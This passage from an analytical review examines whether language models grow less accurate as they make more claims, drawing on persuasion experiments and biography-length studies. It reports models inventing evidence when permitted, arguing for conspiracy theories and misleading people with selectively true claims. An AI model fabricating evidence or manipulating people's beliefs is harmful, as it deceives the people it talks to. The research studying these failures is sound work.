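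The instruction to lead with the most compelling evidence could also affect the order of the claims, because the most compelling fact isn't necessarily the one the model is most likely to get right. A surprising figure from a little-known survey may be more compelling than a well-known fact, but also more likely to be wrong. A model that follows the instruction may therefore put some of its least reliable claims first, whereas facts exhaustion requires the most reliable claims to come first.

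A cleaner experiment would keep the wording the same and change only the number of facts requested, asking for five in one condition and twenty-five in another. The existing data could also help, because the norms and debate prompts produced about 12 claims per conversation in Study 3 without asking the model to cite studies or find new information. If their accuracy was close to that of the basic prompt, which produced only 4 claims, the number of claims would look less important than the wording. The supplement doesn't allow this comparison because it reports accuracy only for the information prompt and for the other seven prompts combined.

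### Similar numbers of claims, different error rates

If the number of claims were the main cause of errors, models that know about the same amount and make similar numbers of claims should have similar error rates. The two versions of GPT-4o are a good test because the researchers treat them as equal in scale and different only in OpenAI's post-training.

Without any training for persuasion, the March 2025 version had an accurate share 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version. It also made far more claims, so this comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. However, the August version under the information prompt made about as many claims as the March version under the other prompts:

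- The August version made 10.9 claims per conversation, and 84 percent were accurate.
- The March version made 9.4 claims per conversation, and 78 percent were accurate.

The March version was less accurate even though it made slightly fewer claims and these conversations didn't include the information prompt, which could have pushed it towards unfamiliar facts. Running out of facts doesn't easily explain this. OpenAI's newer post-training may have made the model more likely to assert things when its confidence was low, or to give precise figures.

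GPT-4.5 shows the same pattern. In Study 2, it made 8.0 claims under the other prompts, 70 percent of them accurate, while the August GPT-4o made 11.6 under the information prompt, 73 percent of them accurate. In Study 3, the same comparison gave 82 percent for GPT-4.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 again made fewer claims. The gaps are small, but GPT-4.5 is probably a much larger model and should have more facts to draw on.

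Knowing more seems to improve accuracy when post-training is the same. The researchers gave a range of open models identical training for ordinary conversation and found that accuracy rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in pre-training. In Study 1, the accurate share was 40 percent for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and 74 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. The relationship did not hold among commercial models. In Study 2, GPT-3.5 had an accurate share of 83 percent, 13 points higher than GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later.

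These results don't rule out facts exhaustion. A model's error rate could start high and still rise as it makes more claims. But differences in post-training clearly have a large effect on error rates, and a theory based only on the number of claims would not account for that effect.

### Reward modelling

Reward modelling can change the number of claims without changing the prompt. In Study 2, the researchers applied it to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 drafts at each turn added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

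Even one additional claim is a sizeable increase, because Study 2 conversations averaged only about 5 claims across all eight prompts (a figure that includes the commercial models). If the Llama models started with 4.5 claims and an error rate of 25 percent, the drop in accuracy implies a marginal error rate of about 36 percent. That is typical of the figures in the table, so the arithmetic alone isn't evidence against the models running out of true claims.

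The better objection is that the models were far from running out of good claims. Study 2 conversations under the information prompt averaged about 9 claims. A model that can make 9 claims about an issue is unlikely to run out of good ones by the fifth or sixth, unless it had very few to begin with.

The selection process suggests a simpler explanation. The same model wrote the replies with and without reward modelling, so it had the same facts available and the same tendency to guess. Reward modelling changed only which of its drafts was used. If drafts with bold or precise claims tend to score higher, choosing the highest-scoring draft will make the conversation less accurate from the first turn.

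When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The scoring model therefore probably didn't give responses higher scores for containing false claims, and the errors look more like a by-product of whatever it did score highly.

Reward modelling had less effect on the commercial models. In Study 3, it added about 0.3 claims and lowered the accurate share by 0.3 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would leave the scoring model with less to choose from.

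### Fine-tuning raised accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, improved accuracy. The researchers trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1. The fine-tuned models made slightly more claims (0.42 more per conversation), yet the share of claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. The models were not noticeably more persuasive.

Adding claims to an otherwise unchanged conversation can't reduce the number of errors. Suppose the original models made 5 claims per conversation and a quarter were wrong, giving 1.25 errors. The fine-tuned models would then make about 5.4 claims with a fifth wrong, giving 1.1 errors. If the other claims were unchanged, the added ones would need a negative error rate, which is impossible, so the other claims must have become more accurate too.

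The likely reason is that the Llama models were copying a more accurate model. Most of the training conversations probably came from the August GPT-4o, since it was the only model in the second, larger round of Study 1. In that study, 85 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 74 and 69 percent for the two Llama models. The Llama models may have learned from it which kinds of claims to make and avoid.

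This result is partly consistent with facts exhaustion. The second round of Study 1 used the same issues as Study 2, so the training conversations contained facts that the Llama models could later reuse. Fine-tuning may have given the models more good facts as well as changing their behavior.

The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned models received none of the eight strategy prompts. The models they were compared with did receive them, so one in eight of the comparison conversations used the information prompt. If that prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points, as it did for the GPT models, removing it would raise the comparison models' average accuracy by at most about 2 points. The other prompts may also have affected accuracy, so the 4.9-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

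### A model told to make things up

In one part of Study 2, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model that it could invent evidence. The prompt described an "unscrupulous canvasser" who could fabricate data and research findings whenever they would be more persuasive than the truth. If caution normally keeps a model from making false claims, this instruction should remove much of that caution.

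The share of claims rated accurate was only 2.5 percentage points lower than under the ordinary information prompt, and it stayed above 70 percent. The model was also no more persuasive.

The ordinary information prompt may already have removed most of the model's caution, so that the new instruction had little further effect. But the instruction permitted lying without requiring it, so the model may instead have used real evidence when it had some. Some fabricated claims may also have been plausible enough to pass the fact-check. The result does show that explicit permission to fabricate can matter less than ordinary differences between models. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, neither of which had been told to lie, was five times as large as the effect of the instruction.

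### The missing comparison within conversations

The most direct test would be to track accuracy over the course of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted claims from each message separately, so they could compare early messages with late ones, but their published tables don't include this comparison. They also did not release the conversation logs, to protect participants' privacy.

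For the March GPT-4o, the competing explanations imply different error rates in the first message. Under the information prompt, the model made about four claims per message. If accuracy declined along the straight line above, about 17 percent of the claims in its first message should be wrong. If the prompt made all claims equally unreliable, about 38 percent should be wrong.

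## Later persuasion experiments with newer models

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used the information prompt to request different kinds of claims as well as more of them. In other experiments since then, researchers have limited how much a model could write, tried newer models, or had a model argue for false conclusions. One of these experiments, on the 2024 US election, compared early messages with late ones.

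### Fewer claims under the same prompt

The 2026 contest between AI and human debaters comes closest to directly testing claim volume. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same information prompt, which asks for evidence, to an unrestricted AI and to one held to human length and speed. The restricted AI's prompt also included a target length. Models followed the target only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day until the average message was about as long as a debater's. They also delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. The delay doesn't affect what a model writes, so the fall from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12 must come mainly from the length limit.

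The limit cut the number of words by a larger proportion than the number of claims. The same thing happened in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. For one group, the researchers told the model to keep its replies "as short as possible while still being persuasive".

| Experiment and condition | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
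|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 debates, unrestricted AI | about 1,900 | about 37 | 1.9 |
| 2026 debates, restricted AI | about 325 | about 12 | 3.7 |
| Conspiracy theories, ordinary replies | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| Conspiracy theories, short replies | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 |

The word totals for the 2026 debates are words per message multiplied by the average number of turns, which is 294 × 6.5 for the unrestricted AI and 51 × 6.4 for the restricted AI, based on its target message length. The restricted AI wrote about 80 percent fewer words but made only about two-thirds fewer claims, so it must have cut mostly explanation and other material that isn't a claim. If its claims were more accurate than the unrestricted AI's, accuracy would fall with claims per conversation and rise with claims per hundred words.

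They should have been more accurate if facts exhaustion is right, and no different if the constant-rate account is right. Of the unrestricted AI's 37 claims, 25 were additional, which is enough for a real difference to show. By the earlier formula, if those 25 had an error rate 15 points higher than the first 12, the overall rate would rise by about 10 points.

The paper's main text gives no error rate for either condition and leaves the breakdown to an appendix. The comparison therefore shows that a length limit reduces the number of claims, but not that it makes the remaining claims more reliable. Even a clear difference in accuracy would need care to interpret, because a model limited to 50 words may leave out the year or source of a figure, which can make the claim easier or harder to confirm.

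### Some models were more accurate than people

The main text reports that accuracy "varied widely" between models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. The AI persuaders in the debates were ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6). They all used the information prompt and argued about the same ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age and keeping the monarchy.

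The human persuaders made far fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the elite debaters, a 54 percent increase, so they must have started with about 3 and ended with between 4 and 5. They had done about eight hours of paid research before the first contest. It's hard to believe they ran out of true facts after three claims, so any mistakes they made probably had other causes, such as misremembering a figure while typing.

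Some models were more accurate than the debaters, although the average AI conversation had about 37 claims. If facts exhaustion made every persuader unreliable after a certain number of claims, all the models should have been less accurate than the debaters. (The main text doesn't give claim counts for each model, so the accurate ones may have made fewer than 37.) Facts exhaustion could still hold for each model separately. A model that knows more about the monarchy might make 37 claims before its accuracy starts to fall, while another starts guessing after 10. In that case, we could learn little about how far to trust a conversation from its number of claims unless we also knew which model wrote it.

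Another 2026 experiment found a low error rate when a chatbot made a moderate number of claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether telling people that a chatbot means to persuade them makes it less persuasive. Its 1,448 conversations contained 12,681 claims, or about 9 each, and 95.7 percent scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. More than half of the remaining claims scored exactly 50, so only about 2 percent scored lower. In the 2025 experiments, the March version of GPT-4o made a similar number of claims per conversation without the information prompt, and about 22 percent scored 50 or below. The experiments covered different issues and may have checked claims differently, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to take seriously.

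Accuracy also varied by topic, with the share of accurate claims ranging from 83.5 to 99.3 percent across the 60 issues in *Toward Meaningful Transparency*. The chatbot may have run out of true claims on issues it knew little about, or its error rate may be higher on obscure issues regardless of how many claims it makes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every condition had about two claims per message.

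### One prompt, different effects

The information prompt doesn't affect every model the same way. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared the prompt from the 2025 experiments with a plain instruction to persuade. Their first experiment had 12,988 American participants, and the chatbots argued either against a higher minimum wage or for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition.

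GPT-4.1 increased the share of people on its side by 17.1 percentage points with the plain prompt, but by only 12.7 points with the information prompt. The other three models did slightly better with the information prompt, by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8 for Grok 4 and 1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these gains is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues compared how persuasive the two prompts were, but didn't report how many claims the models made under each or how many were accurate. So GPT-4.1 may have made many more claims that people found unconvincing, or it may have made about the same number under both prompts. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, about a third of what the unrestricted AI wrote in the 2026 debates, which left less room for additional claims.

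The information prompt increased the number of claims in the 2025 experiments, but it may not do so with newer models, so researchers need to count the claims again for each new one.

### True claims for false conclusions

A model should run short of true supporting claims sooner when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The researchers checked these theories and found that 91 percent were false.

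The first three of their four experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard model. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the prompt instead required accurate and truthful arguments.

Each conversation contained about 35 claims, many of them background or commentary. The researchers focused on the 12 or 13 that were concrete enough to check and relevant to the theory. They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40 out of 100, a stricter test for falsehood than the cut-off of 50 in the UK experiments.

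| Version of GPT-4o | Checkable claims per conversation | False when arguing for the theory | False when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent | 12.9 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to invent | 12.6 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, required to be truthful | 12.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Most claims supporting the theories were not false, even when the model was free to lie. Their average accuracy score rose from 67.5 for the standard model to 85.6 with the truth requirement. For claims against the theories, the average rose only from 87.0 to 89.9.

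Between the second and third experiments, the number of claims barely changed, while the share that were false fell by about three quarters. When arguing for a theory, the standard model would have made about 2.9 false claims per conversation with permission to invent and about 0.7 with the truth requirement. Making 0.6 fewer claims explains only about 0.1 of that drop. The rest comes from a lower error rate. (These are rough figures, because the claim counts cover both sides of the argument.)

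When arguing for a mostly false theory, GPT-4o could find about 11 claims that the checker didn't rate as false. When it was allowed to invent claims, it used about 10 such claims and added invented ones. A shortage of true claims doesn't explain the inventions, since the model had more true claims available than it used.

A false theory can have many true claims in its favour because a claim can make a theory seem more likely without coming close to proving it. Someone arguing that a government faked a disaster can truthfully point out that it kept other programmes secret, that witnesses disagreed, and that some files are still closed. Costello and colleagues call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering". There are many more true claims to draw on if they only have to suggest the conclusion.

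But with the truth requirement, the model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model had often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. This could be a sign of a real shortage of supporting facts. These failures may also make the remaining claims look better, because the theories with the least true evidence would drop out of the average. When the model did argue for the theory truthfully, it changed beliefs only 64 percent as much as the standard model did when it could make claims up. Strong true claims were probably harder to find than true claims in general.

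Permission to invent nearly quadrupled the false share when the standard model argued for the theories, but made little difference when it argued against them (4.5 percent false with permission, 4.0 percent with the truth requirement). The model seems to have invented evidence mostly when the true evidence was weak. This could also explain why, in the 2025 experiment, a Llama model's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when researchers told it that it could fabricate. That model argued about ordinary policies, where both sides usually have plenty of real evidence.

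Weak evidence therefore seems to make a model more likely to invent claims, and the instructions affect whether it does. But these error rates don't show whether the false claims came after the true ones.

Costello and colleagues recruited participants for the second and third experiments separately, which weakens the comparison because the people and their chosen theories may have differed. But the share of claims against the theories that were false hardly changed between the two experiments, which suggests that the two groups of conversations were fairly similar.

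### Newer models that lied more

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. When arguing for the theories, the models differed enormously:

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as told | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% |

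GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so we can't tell from its low figure how many true claims it could have found in favour. The other three models had much higher shares of false claims than the older GPT-4o did with the same permission.

These models also wrote more, about 2,580 words per conversation compared with 1,250 for standard GPT-4o, and the researchers checked roughly 25 claims per conversation. At 25 claims, Gemini's false share would leave only about 3 that weren't false, whereas GPT-4o made about 11 when it had to be truthful. Gemini was released more than a year after GPT-4o, so it's very unlikely that the longer conversations made it run out of true claims about famous conspiracy theories after only three.

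Part of the difference may come from models repeating the theory itself, since the researchers counted direct statements of it along with the evidence for it. A model that keeps rewording the claim that the moon landing was faked adds a false claim each time without using up any facts. Still, a newer model isn't automatically more accurate, and its tendency to make things up can affect its accuracy more than its factual knowledge does. A truthful version of the same experiment with Gemini or Grok would show how many of the false claims they could have avoided.

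### From the first message to the last

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison between early and late messages that the 2025 UK experiments lacked. An AI system argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, and a model with web search scored the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose during the conversation, by about 5.6 points per message on average. The published regression coefficients give the following estimates, assuming the two sides had about the same number of messages:

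| AI message | Arguing for Harris | Arguing for Trump | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88 | 53 | 35 |
| Second | 89 | 63 | 26 |
| Third | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| Fourth | 92 | 83 | 9 |

Facts exhaustion predicts the opposite. The pro-Trump messages were least accurate at the start, when the system had used none of its facts, and improved the most. David Rand is an author of both this study and the 2025 UK experiments. Science News quoted him as saying that someone who needs a million facts will run out of good ones.

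The result doesn't show whether models run out of true claims in longer conversations, since four messages may be too few for that to happen. The system also combined GPT-4o with a model from Perplexity, an AI search company, to give up-to-date answers, so it could probably bring in new facts at each turn. The scores apply to whole messages, so they reflect the mix of facts and opinion as well as the accuracy of each claim. The first message answered a participant's general statement about the candidates, which may have prompted sweeping praise. If later messages answered narrower questions, they could have scored higher even if the system's factual claims were no more reliable.

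### Why the pro-Trump messages scored lower

The pro-Trump messages scored an average of 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris ones over the conversation. There may be fewer true claims in Trump's favour, the models may be worse at finding them, or the checker may have been biased.

Vargiu and Nai argue in a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". On this view, the AI would have fewer usable facts for one side. If it had been running out of facts for that side, however, the accuracy gap between the sides should have widened during the conversation, but it shrank from about 35 points to 9. A shortage of facts could still explain the gap in the first message if the AI began with the claims that were hardest to support. The other results fit this explanation to some extent, since messages about the candidates' personal qualities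 were less accurate than messages about policy.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the gap was peculiar to their system by having 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. The pro-Trump replies were less accurate for every model, by an average of 49 points. The models came from American, Chinese and French companies, so one company's post-training can't be the cause. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could all have picked up the same imbalance. The same checker scored all 12 models, so the test also can't rule out that the checker was unfair.

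GPT-4o on its own scored 54 on these opening replies, compared with 66 for the first messages of the system that combined it with Perplexity's model. The added search probably helped, which suggests that some of the errors came from limits in GPT-4o's recall rather than a lack of true facts. These averages cover both candidates, though, so they don't show whether search helped the pro-Trump side more.

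To test the checker, Lin and colleagues compared a version of it with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. The researchers also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with the checker's evaluations of 80 AI statements. The average response to each evaluation was on the side of agreement.

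Both tests are reassuring about ordinary factual errors. But campaign messages contain more opinion than news articles do, and people who agree with an evaluation they are shown might have given a different score without seeing it. A referee also questioned, in the journal's review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), whether a statement that Trump managed the pandemic well is a factual claim.

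The published examples show that the checker's scores measure one-sidedness and doubtful predictions as well as false facts. One pro-Trump message mentioned his promises to protect Social Security and Medicare. The checker called this accurate but gave it 75, partly because the message left out his earlier contradictory remarks. Another suggested that his economic policies could help businesses develop cleaner technology, and it scored 20 because his past actions indicated the opposite. A pro-Harris paragraph scored 0 for being subjective and biased. If the web contains more criticism of Trump than of Harris, pro-Trump messages would lose more points for omissions, even when all their factual claims were true.

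Results from outside the US election narrow the possible explanations a little. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, accuracy was about the same for both sides, so the checker doesn't always mark down one side of an argument, though this is weak evidence about party bias. Messages for the right-leaning candidate were also less accurate in the Canadian and Polish elections, but only by about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland when the AI could use facts normally. A general bias against the right, in the models or the checker, would have to be much stronger against Trump to produce the American gap.

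In Canada, the researchers also told some of the models not to use facts. The average accuracy score fell by 4.7 points, and the gap between the candidates grew from about 2 points to 7. If making more factual claims lowered accuracy, the score should have risen. Vague praise may be hard to score as accurate, or models may make looser statements when they can't cite anything specific. In Poland, the same instruction made no clear difference.

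The American gap is therefore poor evidence that models run out of true claims. Some pro-Trump arguments lacked solid support, which probably contributed to the gap from the first message, and the way the checker treated omissions and opinions may have made the gap look larger. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to split the messages into single claims, remove the opinions, and have the rest checked by people who don't know which candidate each claim supports.

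## Experiments on answer length and claim order

Biographies avoid many of the problems with campaign messages because they consist mostly of checkable claims, and neither the writer nor the checker has a side to favour. Researchers who study whether models get less accurate as they write more have therefore often used biographies, encyclopedia-style descriptions or sets of factual questions.

### Longer biographies

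Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Palace of Versailles and the Hendra virus. The model was the August 2024 version, also used in the UK persuasion experiments. They varied only the requested length, which was about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They always told the model to include only accurate information and to leave out anything disputable.

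The researchers split each text into small facts and looked for support in Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google results. Biographies were 94.5 percent accurate at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. The accuracy of descriptions fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500.

The last column below gives the marginal error rate from the earlier formula, assuming that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words.

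| Text | Error rate | Error rate among the added facts |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, 100 words | 5.5% | – |
| Biography, 200 words | 7.8% | 10.1% (compared with 100 words) |
| Biography, 500 words | 9.5% | 10.6% (compared with 200 words) |
| Description, 100 words | 1.9% | – |
| Description, 500 words | 3.1% | 3.4% (compared with 100 words) |

Comparing the 100-word and 500-word biographies gives a marginal error rate of 10.5 percent, so the added facts were nearly twice as likely to be wrong as those in the short version. Longer texts may contain more filler, but this barely changes the estimate. If the 500-word biographies had only three times as many facts, the marginal rate would be 11.5 percent. About half of the additional errors would have appeared even at the short version's error rate, because there were more facts.

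The added facts were less reliable straight away, but they didn't keep getting worse. The error rate was about 10 percent in both the second hundred words and the next three hundred. If true claims had been running out steadily, with each hundred words worse than the previous hundred by the same 4.6 points, the 500-word biographies would have had an error rate of nearly 15 percent instead of 9.5.

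### Planted mistakes

Zhao and colleagues then used the biographies to test three explanations for the decline, starting with error propagation. They marked each fact as right or wrong and measured whether errors clustered together. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and close to zero for facts further apart. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a somewhat higher correlation for neighbouring facts, 0.18, but its correlation for facts further apart was also close to zero.

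The researchers also planted mistakes. They had GPT-4o write a biography and then change a detail in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The model then continued from either the original sentence or the altered one.

| Accuracy of | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
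| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted mistakes had almost no effect on what followed. But they were small, because the instructions ruled out any change to the main point of the sentence. A wrong birthday gives a model less to build on than a wrong profession would. GPT-4o also seems to have ignored some of the changes. In one example, the altered sentence placed a Cleveland radio host in Cincinnati, but GPT-4o put his show back on a Cleveland station in the next sentence.

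So minor mistakes in GPT-4o's biographies don't lead to many more, but more serious ones may, particularly on obscure subjects like those in *From Architecture to Output*.

### A very safe first sentence

In the unaltered biographies, accuracy dropped by 5 points between the first sentence and the second, but the average for everything after the first sentence was only about 1 point lower than the accuracy of the second sentence. If accuracy had fallen in a straight line from the second sentence on, it would still have been just under 90 percent at the end.

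The first sentence of a biography usually gives the person's nationality, profession and date of birth, which many texts about that person repeat. GPT-4o therefore begins with especially reliable facts, as the facts exhaustion hypothesis requires, but they seem to last only about a sentence. After that, roughly one fact in eleven is wrong, and this error rate changes little over the remaining 60 or so facts.

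A short biography benefits more from the more accurate first sentence because that sentence makes up a larger part of it. If the first sentence made up a quarter of a 100-word biography and the rest were as accurate as the later sentences in the table, the biography would be about 92 percent accurate. The actual figure was 94.5 percent, so GPT-4o probably also uses safer facts in the other sentences of short biographies. This supports the idea that the model tends to use its more reliable facts, even though its accuracy doesn't decline steadily as it writes.

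### The same section after more text

A model might also make more mistakes because it has more text to keep track of. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for a biography in two sections. The first covered either early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 words to more than 400. The second was always about 200 words on the person's career.

The career section was 92.5 percent accurate after a short section on early life and 92.3 percent accurate after a long one. When the first section was about personal life, the career section was 92.5 percent accurate after a short one and 92.8 percent accurate after a long one. Several hundred more words on another topic therefore made no real difference to accuracy. The experiment never put the career section first, so it would miss an effect that levels off within the first hundred words.

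This result rules out a simple link between position and errors. A fact about someone's career can be as reliable after 400 words as after 100, provided the earlier words were about something else.

### One topic or two

To test for facts exhaustion, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and career in two ways. In the first, it wrote 400 words on each topic in separate replies. In the second, it wrote two replies that each spent 200 words on each topic, with the topics in opposite orders. Both methods therefore produced the same amount of text on each topic.

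Accuracy was 86.0 percent when each reply covered one topic and 88.3 percent when it covered two. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5 and 85.4 percent. Accuracy rose by between 2 and 3 points for all three pairs of topics.

All the replies had the same target length, so length alone can't explain the difference. They varied in how much the model had to write about one topic. If we treat the 400-word text as a 200-word text with another 200 words added, the error rate for early life and career was about 12 percent in the first half and 16 percent in the second, and for early life and personal life it was about 15 and 20 percent.

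Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main reason longer texts are less accurate. The test shows that GPT-4o becomes less accurate when asked for more on a single topic, but it doesn't show that the errors come late, because the published comparison gives only the average accuracy for each kind of reply. If the first 200 words of the longer texts were as accurate as the 200-word texts, the model would be using its best facts first and then running short. If they were less accurate, the request for more text must have changed what the model wrote from the beginning.

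One of the paper's examples suggests that a model can get a fact wrong in a longer text even though it gets the same fact right in a shorter one. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives February 2010 as the date he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. The 200-word version gives 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as an error, and the 500-word version returns to February 2010. The model didn't make this error because it had run out of facts.

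The same biographies also became more specific as they got longer. The three shortest give 1997 as the year Kakru joined the Jammu and Kashmir High Court. The 400-word version gives 7 March 1994, and the 500-word version gives 7 July 2000. At least two of these three years must be wrong if they refer to the same appointment. Exact dates are easier to get wrong than years, so some of the decline may come from a shift in claim type.

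Topic also affects accuracy more than length does. A 500-word general biography was 90.5 percent accurate, but a 400-word reply split between early life and personal life was only 85.4 percent accurate. When GPT-4o chose the content, it could presumably write more about well-documented careers and less about childhoods and marriages. Requiring the less documented topics lowered accuracy by about 5 points, roughly twice the drop from doubling the length on a single topic.

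### Facts requested in a fixed order

In an experiment from *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, 16 fairly small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) answered requests for five facts on each of 600 topics, in an order set by the prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth.

This is not strong evidence that position itself reduces accuracy, because the later questions may have been harder. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and the lists kept them in the order it wrote them. It may well have started with basic facts from the top of the article and moved on to details. The paper doesn't describe any shuffling, which would have made the questions at each position equally difficult on average.

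The models also answered all 3,000 questions one at a time, so the researchers could check this by comparing accuracy on the first and fifth questions when each was asked alone. But the paper reports single-question accuracy only as an average for each model. The list format seems to lower accuracy, though it may do so by the same amount at every position.

Some of the drop may come from missing answers rather than false claims. The scoring counted a missing answer as wrong, and a small model that has to answer five questions at once may skip the last one. When a persuasive chatbot leaves out a fact, the omission doesn't add an error.

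The paper also reports what it calls momentum. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for fifth answers overall. After three wrong answers, the next was correct 24 percent of the time. Mistakes could be causing more mistakes, but differences between topics could also produce this pattern, since half the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed.

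Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of getting any question right on half the topics and a 20 percent chance on the other half, and no answer affects another. Four correct answers in a row almost always mean the topic is easy, so the next answer has about a 59 percent chance of being right. Three wrong answers usually mean the topic is hard, and the chance falls to about 24 percent. This invented example gives results very close to the reported ones without any error propagation.

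### Earlier findings on position and length

In 2023, *FActScore* reported that every model tested was less accurate in the later parts of the biographies it wrote. The paper attributed this to error propagation and to better-known facts coming first.

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured how cleanly the correct facts in a biography come before the incorrect ones. For each possible dividing point $k$, their score averages the share of correct facts before it and the share of incorrect facts after it. It then takes the highest value:

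$$\text{drift} = \max_k \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share correct up to } k + \text{share incorrect after } k\right)$$

A score of 1 means that every correct fact comes before every incorrect one. Biographies written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 0.78. Picking the best dividing point raises the score even when the order is random, so the researchers also compared the biographies with shuffled versions. More than 40 percent of the original biographies showed a separation that was unlikely to be due to chance.

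They also tried cutting the biographies short at points where the model gave a fairly high probability to ending the text. The average number of facts and the accuracy after each cut allow an estimate of how the error rate changed along the way:

| Part of the biography | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| First 5 facts | 30% |
| Next 9 facts | 49% |
| Remaining 29 facts | 62% |

This decline is much steeper than the one in GPT-4o's biographies and continues after the opening, so it looks more like a model running out of facts. But this version of Llama 2 had only been pre-trained, and it wrote until it reached a length limit. Some of the later errors came from repetitive loops. For example, a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand goes on to call her a former Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World.

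The decline also often began early. In 37 percent of the biographies, the point that best divided correct from incorrect facts fell within the first tenth of the facts. Spataru and colleagues found no correlation between the length of a biography and how cleanly its correct and incorrect facts separated. For very rare people, the biographies seemed to fall into two groups, some with a few correct facts followed by errors and others with a mixture throughout. Facts exhaustion describes the first group well, but not the second, where even the early facts were unreliable.

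Zhao and colleagues cite two other papers with conflicting results. Wei and colleagues (2024), who developed another method for fact-checking long answers, also found that accuracy fell in longer outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that longer descriptions did not contain more errors, but their paper, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), is about models that describe pictures, where an error means naming an object that isn't there. These models can use the picture instead of relying on memory, so their result doesn't directly contradict the others.

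### Running out of things to see

Later work on image captions did find more errors towards the end. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) analysed 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model that takes images as input. Of the objects mentioned in the first claim, 4.1 percent were not in the picture. The share rose to 6.8 percent in the second claim, 9.7 percent in the third and 17.9 percent from the fourth on.

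Researchers can also change how much there is to describe in a picture, which is much harder to do with a model's memory. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) describes two such changes. In one, the researchers cropped the picture to about a third of its area. In the other, they added two sentences describing the picture to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made errors appear earlier in the model's description.

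The paper presents this as evidence that context matters and that length alone doesn't explain the errors. But we would also expect this if the model were running out of things to describe. Cropping removes objects, and describing the main contents in advance leaves the model with the less obvious ones. Describing the main contents first is similar to the information prompt's request for unfamiliar facts, which may also make a model start guessing sooner.

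### Newer models and harder tasks

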